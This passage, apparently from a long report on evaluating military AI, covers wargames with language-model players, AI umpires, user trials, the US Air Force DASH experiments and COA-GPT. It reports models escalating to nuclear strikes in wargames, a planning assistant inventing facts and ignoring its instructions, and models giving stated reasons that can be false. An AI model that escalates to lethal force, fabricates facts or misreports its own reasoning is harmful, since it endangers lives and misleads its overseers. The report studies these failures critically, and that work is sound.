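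They suggest that the game's objectives may cause the escalation. Payne attributes it to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay for War on the Rocks, blame training text that contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. If they had run the second and third set-ups three times each, and three of the six runs had gone nuclear, all three would have been in the same set-up one time in ten by chance alone.

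Their games also differed from Payne's in that players wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and at first had no assigned goal. League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effects of these two differences. One fixed version of one model would play one scenario under all four combinations of free or menu moves and assigned or self-chosen goals. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. With 300 runs split evenly among the combinations, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points between games with and without an assigned goal.

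The explanations could also all be partly right. A model might have learned from its training text a tendency to escalate that appears only when someone gives it a goal. Escalation caused by the goal could still do harm, because a headquarters that used such a model would almost certainly give it one. The designer would then need a requirement for how staff word the goal, and would have a reason to test several wordings.

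### AI staff assistants

A game with an AI assistant is the closest of the three roles to a user trial, because intended users can work with the model they might one day have, though the job around it can be fictional. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced *Snow Globe*, a program that lets AI, people or both carry out any stage of a text-based wargame. The CIA journal article *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes its use in games about future intelligence work, in which officers try out selected AI assistants in an unclassified setting and say what works. The officers use real assistants in proposed workflows that may never exist.

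Testing a working AI model in a wargame is a good way to find missing functions and awkward procedures, but it gives weaker evidence that an assistant improves decisions. A Small Wars Journal article reports that AI helped novice planners work faster and understand doctrine better in a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college. Novices also learn from instructors and practice, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed without a comparable group working unaided.

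An AI assistant can also help the analysts instead of the players. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed game data to an AI system called MAGE, kept its findings apart from their own and compared the two sets afterwards, which stops analysts from simply adopting the system's conclusions. The AI tools could have trouble recognising which player decisions mattered operationally and connecting information spread across sources.

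### AI umpires

An AI umpire affects every player, because its rulings determine the situation they all face. According to War Room, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in academic year 2026. The US Air Force instead connects planning tools and AI to existing simulations through a system called WarMatrix, which it first used in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026.

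The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that more than 150 participants played six moves, each representing 24 hours. Physics-based models informed the outcomes, and the system logged decisions and evidence. According to the release, human judgment remained central to adjudication. In January, however, Air Force official Thomas Lawhead had said that the system could adjudicate "instead of humans" (quoted in Heckmann, 2026, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*). These statements could both be true if the simulation decides individual engagements while people judge the campaign.

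The U.S. Air Force briefing *WarMatrix* claims that users cut the time needed to develop a wargame or an operational plan by 70 to 80 percent. It puts the old process at 12 to 18 months, so the new one would take roughly 2.5 to 5.5 months. Lawhead put the old process at six months to a year, which would make the new figure one to four months. Nobody outside the service appears to have checked the saving. The first game is evidence that a large group could use the system for two weeks. Showing whether its rulings were any better would require comparing them with those of human umpires or with measurements.

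Faster simulation also has limited value while people still make the decisions. Stassis reports that in late 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour move would take less than nine seconds to compute, but players would still need hours to plan it. Global 21's simulation and AI tools also required more computing equipment, specialists and floor space.

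### An AI umpire's disagreements with itself

A language model can rule on the same action twice without remembering its first answer, so evaluators can measure how consistent its rulings are. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses 378 player actions from nine games. In these games, a player states the odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and changed only how the adjudicator set the target.

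| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed when the same AI ruled again |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook, from the player's stated odds | None, because the formula is fixed |
| Semi-rigid | An AI that adjusts the rulebook's number and gives reasons | 3 to 6 percent |
| Free | An AI alone | 14 to 16 percent |
| Panel | The median of four AIs from different developers | Not measured |

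In one example, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Under the free method, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same action failed.

Each game had 42 actions, and an AI that ruled freely on them would change about six outcomes per game on a second run, compared with one to three under the semi-rigid method. In live play, each changed outcome would also affect later moves, but Epstein's players were scripted and could not respond to the changes. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same AI, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

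The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 the other way, so the number of successes rose by only eight. A team that checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes. The panel's members never reported being too unsure to rule, and the panel was no more likely to depart from the rulebook on the cases where its members disagreed most.

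How much the exercise's conclusions changed when an AI repeated the rulings depended largely on how many rulings each conclusion relied on. One published finding, that a new generation of AI agents resumes its predecessors' work, relied on 15 rulings across the nine games. The number of games that supported it changed in every repeat. For a finding that relied on 190 rulings, the number changed in only one repeat, by one game.

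Epstein applies the same reasoning to AI systems that grade essays, long tasks and other work with no single correct answer. A fixed scoring rule corresponds to rigid adjudication, and a rubric that the grader may adjust to semi-rigid adjudication. Epstein considers the usual arrangement, in which an AI reads a rubric and picks a score, closest to free adjudication. Epstein recommends that anyone who publishes AI-graded results state the method, the exact model and settings, the number of graded items behind each conclusion, and how often the grader contradicts itself.

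The advice is sensible, but the experiment tested wargame rulings, not graded work. It had no correct answers to compare with, so it measured only consistency. An AI that starts from the rulebook's number would probably vary less than one that starts from nothing, but it could be consistently wrong. All the data come from one exercise, and Epstein belongs to the organisation that built it. The easiest lesson for a wargame team to apply is to have the AI rule again on the few actions that decide the main conclusions, and to send any rulings that change to a human umpire.

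### Many runs of one model

League and Dawson point out that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players take months to complete a few dozen. AI players could therefore supply the 93 games per version that a comparison of victories can require, but a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to games by a thousand different players. League and Dawson compare these runs to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

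Suppose that language models use nuclear weapons in half of all games on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models. A thousand runs of one model would measure that model's rate to within about 1.6 points, but as an estimate of the average for all language models, the result would typically still be off by about 20 points. Ten runs each of ten models would reduce that error to about 8 points with a tenth of the computing. The 8-point figure assumes that the models' biases are unrelated, which is doubtful if they were trained on much of the same text.

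Using copies of one model in the same game creates a related problem. Discover's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* describes games in which one AI system played all the countries. This is a reasonable way to characterise that system, but every player has the same blind spots. If a model both advises Blue and plays Red, Red is unlikely to exploit a weakness in Blue's plan that the model fails to detect. Using different models for the two sides reduces this risk, and using a human Red team reduces it further.

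### Prompts, human commanders and model versions

A prompt can determine a result as thoroughly as a bad rule can. Wolfe's escalation penalty and League and Dawson's assigned goal pushed their models in opposite directions. Evaluators can run each game with several prompts that a reasonable designer might have written, and attribute any conclusion that changes with the wording to the prompt.

Models also differ from the commanders they replace, though not always in the same way. Wolfe's experts thought ChatGPT too measured to play the Kremlin convincingly. *AI Arms and Influence* cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, and barely responded to differences between opponents. No single correction would fix both excessive restraint and excessive aggression. Panda and Reddie hold that wargame data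 are fundamentally human data. League and Dawson agree that games between AIs reveal little about how people would fight, but they want to study AI decisions in their own right, because future decision-makers may be teams of people and machines.

Comparing a model with real commanders in a historical game can be misleading, because the model may already have learned what happened. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the simulated world. They suggest starting from the historical record and changing more of it in each game, to find the point at which a model stops reproducing history.

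Computer logs make it easier to trace what happened in a game than a note-taker's memory does. They are less reliable as evidence of why it happened, since a model's stated reasons can be inconsistent or false. Payne's procedure partly addresses this by requiring each model to forecast its opponent's move before acting. Evaluators can check a forecast against what the opponent did, but they can only judge how persuasive a stated reason is.

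Each result comes from a particular model version and may not hold for others. Payne's games, for instance, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Some tendencies may persist across versions. *AI Arms and Influence* reports striking parallels with how an earlier generation of models behaved in simple games of cooperation and betrayal, although this judgement compares two quite different kinds of game. League and Dawson propose storing models locally so that a vendor's update cannot change them during a study. They acknowledge that this would exclude the newest commercial models, which may be the ones that decision-makers use.

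## User trials and experiments with prototypes

Once the vehicle-marking tool runs on real drone video and has a screen that analysts can operate, evaluators can watch analysts use it in their normal work instead of inventing a job for them in a wargame. A user trial shows where people go wrong with the tool, and an experiment shows whether they do the job better with it.

### A trial from start to finish

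Planning starts with the decision that the trial should inform, for example whether the marking tool is ready for the analysts of one brigade. The project team can then hold a *premortem*, a short meeting in which members list reasons why the project might fail. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* and say that it can take less than an hour. The reasons can concern the evaluation as well as the system, for instance that all the test footage comes from summer.

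Next, the evaluators choose the users. Hoffman and colleagues consider experienced operators essential, and would add novices to see what happens when people first learn the tasks. For the marking tool, the evaluators need analysts of the ranks that will use it, preferably including some who did not volunteer, since volunteers may like new software more than their colleagues do.

The tasks should resemble real work in the ways that affect how people use the tool, including how often a truck appears. Suppose the tool marks 90 percent of military trucks and, by mistake, 10 percent of tractors. If half the vehicles in the test footage are trucks and the rest are tractors, 90 percent of the tool's marks will be right. If only one vehicle in 50 is a truck, about 16 percent will be right. Analysts who do well in a trial with plenty of trucks may be accepting marks out of habit, which in a sector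 with few trucks would lead them to report many tractors as trucks. Testing with a realistic mix takes a lot of analysts' time, since an analyst has to look at 500 vehicles to see ten trucks, so evaluators may have to run a few long sessions with that mix and many short ones with more trucks.

Before the test, evaluators should give users roughly the training that ordinary units will get. If an engineer spends a day explaining why the detector confuses tractors with trucks, the results will apply only to analysts who have had the same training. It also helps to record the first few attempts separately. One person told Hoffman and colleagues that he would not use an AI system he couldn't understand within ten tries, and another wanted a new tool to succeed on 85 percent of the key tasks at first use. These are two people's opinions, but users may give up on a tool that takes a month of practice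 to work well.

The evaluators also need a baseline, a measurement of how well the job goes without the tool. Existing records are the easiest baseline to obtain. Hoffman and colleagues describe the redesign of a workstation on AWACS, a radar aircraft used to direct air defence, after an analysis found 40 problems with the existing interface. Eighteen operators had about five hours to learn and use the new interface, compared with hundreds of hours of practice on the old one. Their performance was still notably better than the earlier performance recorded in archived data.

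Operators had less practice with the new workstation, which makes the improvement more convincing. But an archived baseline comes from another occasion, when the tasks may have been harder or the operators less attentive. Evaluators can avoid most of these doubts by collecting their own baseline in the same week with similar footage.

During the sessions, software logs what the analysts do, and observers note what the log cannot show, such as an analyst squinting at a mark or asking a neighbour. Evaluators should not help the analysts, who won't have that help in service. A pilot session with one or two people usually reveals instructions that make no sense, so evaluators can correct them before the full trial and discard only the pilot results.

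The debrief comes last, after any questionnaires. Evaluators can replay particular cases and ask, "Why did you accept this mark?", which produces better answers than asking whether the tool was useful. They should also talk to people individually before any group discussion, so that a major's opinion doesn't sway the others.

### What to measure

| Measure | Meaning | In the marking trial | How it can mislead |
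|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of cases with the right result | Compare analysts' answers with a record of where the trucks were | It counts a missed truck and a bombed tractor as equal |
| Time | How long it takes to get a usable result | From the start of the video to a confirmed position | It may leave out work by people who prepare the data or check the output |
| Workload | The effort that the task demands of a person | A questionnaire after each session | A low score may mean that people have stopped checking |
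| Situation awareness | Knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next | Pause the video, blank the screen and ask where the vehicles were heading | The interruption disturbs the task |
| Trust | How willing people feel to depend on the tool | A questionnaire | People may say that they trust a tool and still check everything |
| Reliance | What people do with the tool's output | Log each answer that they accept or overrule | They may have reached the same answer without the tool |

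A common workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration.

Evaluators should name one main measure before the trial. If they test six independent measures at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will appear to show an effect even if the tool changes none of them.

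Trust and reliance are easy to confuse because one often leads to the other. Trust is an attitude that people can report, while reliance is behaviour that evaluators have to observe. High reliance is good only when the tool is right, so evaluators need to know the correct answer in every case.

### A worked example of reliance

Suppose each of 100 video clips shows one vehicle, and the tool labels it military or civilian. The tool is right in 80 clips. Analysts see its label and either accept it or choose the other one.

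| | Analysts accept | Analysts overrule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 (team right) | 8 (team wrong) | 80 |
| Tool wrong | 12 (team wrong) | 8 (team right) | 20 |

Analysts overrule the tool 16 times, correcting eight mistakes and rejecting eight correct labels. The team therefore scores 72 + 8 = 80, the same as the tool alone.

The analysts accepted 84 percent of the labels overall, including 90 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the incorrect ones. Researchers call accepting incorrect output *over-reliance* and rejecting correct output *under-reliance*. The gap between the two rates shows that the analysts could, to some extent, tell correct labels from incorrect ones. If they had accepted 84 percent of the labels at random, the team would have scored only about 70 percent.

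Suppose the designers add a warning that makes analysts more suspicious of every label, so that they accept 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 60 to 40 percent, but the team scores 76, from 64 right labels accepted and 12 wrong ones rejected. The tool would help more if it showed analysts something that helped them tell right labels from wrong ones, such as a close-up of the wheels. If they then accepted 72 right labels and 6 wrong ones, the team would score 86.

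Whether 80 is a good score depends on how many clips analysts get right without the tool. If they get 70, the tool has helped them. If they get 85, it has made them worse, even though they accept most of its advice and may say they like it.

Both acceptance rates also need to be based on enough cases. The 60 percent comes from only 20 wrong labels, so even if the cases are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. To tell whether analysts relied on the label or would have given the same answer anyway, evaluators can ask them to judge some clips before they see the label, and count how often they change their answers. The drawback is that analysts who have already given an answer may treat the tool's label differently.

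### What an experiment adds

Evaluators can compare the tool fairly with unaided work by using *random assignment*. They toss a coin or use a computer to decide which analysts get the tool, so that skill, experience and enthusiasm differ between the groups only by chance. If analysts chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic would probably take the tool, and evaluators could not tell whether the tool or the enthusiasm produced the result.

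Alternatively, everybody can work both with and without the tool in *counterbalanced order*, with half starting with the tool and half without. Suppose the tool adds 4 points to an analyst's score, and practice adds 6 between the first session and the second. If everybody works unaided first, the tool will appear to add 10 points. If half start with the tool, the difference is −2 points for them and 10 for the others, and the average is the correct 4. Evaluators should also use two sets of clips of similar difficulty and swap which set is used with the tool.

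Counterbalancing works badly if what people learn in one condition changes how they behave in the other. An analyst who uses the tool for an hour may learn that trucks tend to park along the north edge of the wood, and then look there when working unaided. If that is likely, using a separate group for each condition is safer, although it requires more people.

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, followed this pattern with a prototype planning assistant. Participants guarded a simulated industrial site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit or emergency services to deal with threats. The assistant combined three language-model agents. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start, another suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and the third answered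 questions.

Ten participants each completed four sessions. Two sessions had five threats in ten minutes and two had fourteen that could overlap, and participants had the assistant in one session of each kind. The order followed a Latin square, in which each condition appears once in each position, but the balance was approximate because ten people don't divide evenly among four orders. In the unaided sessions the assistant's window stayed on the screen but did not update, which kept the layout the same. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. They also completed questionnaires on workload and usability, and on trust after the sessions with the assistant. Each visit, including a familiarisation session and a debrief, took up to 90 minutes.

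The assistant gave credible suggestions in real time, but participants dealt with threats no better and no faster when they had it. They used it relatively little, and it distracted them. They also rated workload and usability worse with it, especially when the task was demanding. Price and colleagues also saw the assistant invent facts and fail to follow its instructions. A demonstration of the same software would probably have gone well because the suggestions were sensible, but the comparison showed that they did not improve performance.

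This result may not generalize. The participants were employees of CAE, the company whose researchers built the assistant, and none reported military experience. The simulation already gave a written report on each threat, such as a lost civilian near the fence, and a person who reads that has little need for a language model to suggest sending a guard. Price and colleagues themselves propose more complex scenarios. The experiment was also small and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

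### How many trials are enough

For two separate groups, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials needed in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the evaluators expect without and with the tool. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the tool makes no difference, the experiment will wrongly find one 1 time in 20. The 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent, so the experiment will detect a difference of the expected size four times in five.

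| Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Trials needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 97% | 10 |
| 48% | 90% | 16 |
| 48% | 75% | 48 |
| 48% | 60% | 267 |

The difference enters the formula as a square, so small improvements are very expensive to detect. The formula is an approximation and is too optimistic for small groups. With an exact test, the first row would need about 14 trials per group instead of 10. (Another common version of the formula gives slightly higher numbers, including the 93 wargames per version mentioned earlier, where this one gives 91.)

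The trials also have to be independent, but trials with members of the same crew are not. Crew members hear the same radio and follow the same leader, so if the leader distrusts the tool, the others probably won't use it either. The correlation *r* between crew members' results is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For crews of *m* people, a sample's effective size is its headcount divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With crews of four and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 40 soldiers count as 16 independent participants.

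On those figures, detecting a rise from 48 to 90 percent would take 40 soldiers in each group, and a rise from 48 to 60 percent would take 668. Adding people to existing crews hardly helps. If the ten crews had eight members each, the 80 soldiers would count as about 18 independent participants. Evaluators who can add participants should therefore recruit more crews. The same correction applies when one person handles many cases. Twenty analysts who each judge 50 clips produce 1,000 answers, but if answers from the same analyst have a correlation of only 0.1, they count as about 170 independent answers.

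As in wargames, trials need smaller samples when they use a finer measure than success or failure. Testing each person under every condition, as Price and colleagues did, also reduces the sample needed because it removes differences in skill between people from the comparison.

Hoffman and colleagues argue for small studies on different grounds. They want evaluators to test a few specific hypotheses with realistic work and avoid elaborate designs with many conditions. They report that a senior official said at a meeting that the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because too many had been expensive and slow, and had delivered data that were already obsolete. Their rule of thumb is that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system's design.

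This rule is reasonable for a tool that is supposed to transform a job, but too harsh for one that offers a modest improvement. If the average gain from a tool is half the standard deviation of the gains between people, an experiment in which ten people work both with and without it would detect the gain only about three times in ten. The result from Price and colleagues is therefore good evidence against a large benefit in that task, but weak evidence against a small one. The people who do the job should decide how small a benefit is worth having. Hoffman and colleagues note that in some work, saving one operator a single minute has immense practical value.

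### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The most widely reported recent comparison comes from a US Air Force series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each round lasts about two weeks. Software teams, mostly from companies, build AI tools for one step in the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first round without adding mistakes.

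DASH 2 in July 2025 focused on choosing the best weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), developers first watched crews work unaided, then built and revised their tools, and the final sessions compared people working alone with people using the tools. Researchers also collected workload data. This is close to a proper experiment, although the release does not include the number of crews or the workload results. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

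Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times as many per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, said some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud.

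Subtle mistakes like that take time to find, and the eight-second figure doesn't include that time. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, too many to check by hand in a battle. A better measure would be the time until a person has approved a plan that works.

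In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, which add supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes to the choice of weapon. Six companies and one military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The Air Force's own account is by its public affairs writer Deb Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and the best of them reached 97 percent viability. (Some later reports swap the last two numbers. The Lithuanian news site diena.lt, for instance, has the AI 97 percent faster with 90 percent of its plans acceptable.)

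Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, also said that the systems produced plans in under a minute. That would be at least 95 percent less than 19 minutes, so the published speeds may describe different tools or parts of the task. The fastest tool was not necessarily the most accurate.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 48 to 97 percent, provided that the judges rated at least a few dozen unrelated plans. How many they rated is unknown, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) says who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from machines. The larger problem is that the two sides differed in much more than whether the planner was a machine. Ohlund openly provided most of the following details when Breaking Defense asked.

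The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate a tool's performance even when all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced viable plans 80 percent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91 percent. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, which would show how much of the lead came from one good product.

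The winning company had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The operators got about 20 pages to read beforehand. Some of the machine's advantage therefore came from human work that was not included in the measured time. An army could reasonably do such work in advance, but it could also prepare better reference sheets for its planners.

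The operators were working outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that combined air, space, sea and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put people under stress, as in a real operations centre, but they also took away the classified networks and performance data the operators normally use. The 48 percent figure is probably a poor estimate of how well experienced staff would do on a familiar problem.

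The task, generating courses of action, is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. The simulation did not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The simulation may not have tested whether the tools could avoid the kind of mistake with clouds that Claude had described after DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

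Even without these problems, the headline numbers compare machines with people, whereas the Air Force intends people to work with the machines. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. If so, the measures that matter are the quality of her finished plans and the time they took. An experiment could measure both by giving half the crews the tool and half only the prepared data. Both groups would work on familiar and unfamiliar problems, and judges would rate the plans without knowing which group produced them.

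The Air Force has run at least two further rounds. The May 2026 event, called MASH, joined tools for three functions into one workflow: identifying possible actions against a target, matching weapons to it, and generating the full plan. Developers sat behind the operators and changed the software as they went. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an air battle manager says his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now complete five or six in that time.

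This is a before-and-after comparison, so the improvement includes the effects of the tool, a week of practice and a week of corrections to the software. Crews that spent both weeks without the tool would have shown how much crews improve from practice alone. Asked for results, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends resembled the previous successes (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

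Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH round in July 2026, which included runs with and without the companies' tools. Software showed operators and vendors how each run had gone as soon as it finished. This is good for finding faults, but any changes between runs would leave less evidence about each version, as on the X-62A flights. The release, like the reports on MASH, gives no success rates. DASH 3 therefore remains the only round with published viability figures for both people and machines, and those figures come from a press release.

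### COA-GPT: from a computer game to soldiers

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested a planning assistant in several ways. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model, GPT-4, extracts from military doctrine and a mission description. The assistant produced several plans within seconds, which a commander could choose from and revise. The researchers then ran the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a friendly force had to cross a river and take an objective. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than a human expert or AI trained by trial and error.

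No commander took part in this test. Goecks and Waytowich wrote the human feedback in advance so that every plan received the same feedback. The first instruction told the assistant to make both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send a scout to one bridge and two groups of the remaining non-aviation units towards the enemy artillery. Fixed feedback makes the comparison repeatable, but the researchers chose these tactics, so any improvement that followed was partly the result of their own choices.

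The enemy was also simple: it defended fixed positions, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Each friendly unit followed its opening order for the whole battle. The score added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost, so a plan that traded units one for one would break even, though few commanders would accept that trade. The experiment reasonably tested whether the assistant could turn a written mission into orders that a simulation can carry out, but it could not show how officers would use the assistant.

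The laboratory's COA-GPT team has since begun running regular "Soldier-driven experiments", according to a July 2026 report by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The experiments are meant to identify difficulties that arise when soldiers and AI plan together, and to shape the software with soldiers' feedback. One difficulty is making a commander's intention clear to a machine when the staff is spread over several places. The current version lets leaders draw on a shared map instead of explaining everything in words. Its developers can also swap components without rebuilding the system, which would make it easy to compare two versions with the same soldiers.

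The report gives no numbers from these experiments, and it doesn't say how many soldiers took part, what the experiments compared, or whether plans improved. Their stated purpose suggests that much of the work is formative, closer to a series of user trials than to a test of whether COA-GPT produces better plans than an unaided staff. The claim that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds covers only the time the software takes to write a plan, not the time a staff would need to read, debate and correct it. Soldier experiments are well suited to measuring that time.

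### Showcases at large exercises

COA-GPT also appeared at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise in California in July 2026. Exercises on that scale combine conditions that a laboratory cannot, including dust, poor communications and tired staff, and they also attract companies that want to sell their products.

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations, where more than a dozen contractors showed products and heard directly from soldiers. Staff in an operations centre hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield used a Palantir AI platform to find a target and have an officer approve the strike. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said they made the decision in three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A lieutenant who leads an innovation team estimated that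 two robots had replaced about 40 people in one drill.

The three minutes were measured for one decision, while the two or three hours were recalled from a time when radios, procedures and staff also differed. The figure of 40 people is an estimate by someone whose job is to promote such equipment. Nobody seems to have run the same drill the old way that week. Such figures are at best a reason to run an experiment, and are most useful for planning it. If the true gain were anywhere near 40-fold, a few drills would be enough to detect it.

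The soldiers' comments are more useful, particularly about faults that appear only outdoors. A machine gunner who can't read a screen in desert sunlight has found a real defect, even without a comparison group. But soldiers will complain more politely to a contractor standing beside the product than to an evaluator with no stake in it, and engineers on hand to restart the software can hide how often it fails.

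An exercise could yield better evidence at little extra cost. African Lion's staff practised more than one strike. If the organisers had drawn lots before each drill to decide whether the cell would use the AI platform or its older procedure, and had logged the time taken and whether each target was correct, the showcase would have included a small experiment. One cell's drills would still not be independent of one another, so the organisers would need several cells. They would also have to let the older procedure outperform the platform in some drills in front of the visitors, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

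## How findings change design, tactics and training

Suppose a trial of the vehicle-marking tool shows that analysts report many tractors as military trucks at dusk. The designers could add a close-up of each vehicle to the screen. The brigade could forbid anyone to fire on a vehicle marked at dusk until a second drone has observed it. The instructors could add dusk footage to the course. Each change is a different person's decision. The brigade's order can apply tonight, the new screen may take months, and the new lesson reaches only analysts who have yet to take the course.

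### Recording a finding

The people who act on a trial's findings often did not attend it, so evaluators should record what they saw separately from their explanation of it. For example, "Using version 12, analysts confirmed 14 of 40 tractors at dusk and 4 of 40 at noon" is an observation, while "Tractors and trucks look alike in low light" is an explanation that may be wrong. If the dusk sessions came at the end of a long day, the analysts may have been tired, in which case shorter shifts would help more than close-ups. The evaluators can check this by showing the dusk clips to rested analysts in the morning.

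The record should also name the person who will decide on the change, and it should describe a test of whether the change worked. Without such a test, a brigade may keep a restriction for years after the designers have fixed the fault behind it.

### How much evidence a change needs

A change is worth making if the probability that the fault is real, multiplied by what the change would save if it is, exceeds the cost of the change. The probability must therefore be higher than the cost divided by the saving.

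| Change | Cost | Saving if the fault is real | Fault must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk clips in the course | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Close-ups on the screen | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Thermal cameras on the drones | 60 | 80 | 75% |

Changes to training usually need the least evidence and changes to hardware the most, but the money, time and possible harm involved in a particular change matter more than whether it affects design, tactics or training. Two confused users are enough reason to reword a button. Adding thermal cameras should wait for an experiment, and for measurements showing that users can distinguish a truck from a tractor in the images. Lessons can also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. They take time from other lessons, and a lesson about a fault that doesn't exist teaches people to distrust a tool that works.

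Loosening a tactical restriction should require stronger evidence than adding one. A few bad incidents can justify a temporary ban on firing at targets marked at dusk. Letting the artillery fire without an analyst's check calls for far stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill a farmer. But restrictions can also be dangerous, since a crew defending itself against incoming missiles may die while waiting for a second person to check the target.

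A wargame finding should usually become a hypothesis or a draft requirement first, because the game's rules may have helped to produce it. If Blue's players fire on marks that nobody has checked, for example, the evaluators can write a hypothesis for a mock-up session ("officers under time pressure fire on unchecked marks"). Or the designers can add a draft requirement ("the screen shall show whether an analyst has checked a mark"), together with the test that will confirm or remove it. Tactics need the same caution, so a field exercise could try out the use of robots as bait from RAND's game.

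Testing first is often cheaper as well. Suppose wargames produce 20 suspected faults, of which 8 are real, and each fix costs 5 units. Fixing all 20 would cost 100 units. If the team first tests each suspected fault for 1 unit, and the test is right nine times in ten, it will on average fix 7.2 real faults and 1.2 imaginary ones. The tests and fixes will cost 62 units, and the tests will miss 0.8 real faults. Testing first is the better choice unless a missed fault costs more than about 48 units.

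Some wargame findings don't depend on the game's rules. If nobody in the game can say who has the authority to switch the tool off, the gap is in the sponsor's plans, and the sponsor can close it the next day.

### Design: six dimensions of human control

Designers need requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check, and "the analyst must stay in control" does not meet that need. A NATO research group spent four years on this problem and published its final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025. *Meaningful human control* is the usual term for real, not just formal, human influence over an AI system. The group's working description, which Boardman and McNeish quote, is that people can make informed choices in time to influence the system, to produce an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

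An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The research group drafted example requirements for each dimension, with blanks in square brackets. The table condenses the requirements that Boardman and McNeish list and adds a way the marking tool could fail each one.

| Dimension | Example requirement: the system shall provide... | How the marking tool could fail |
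|---|---|---|
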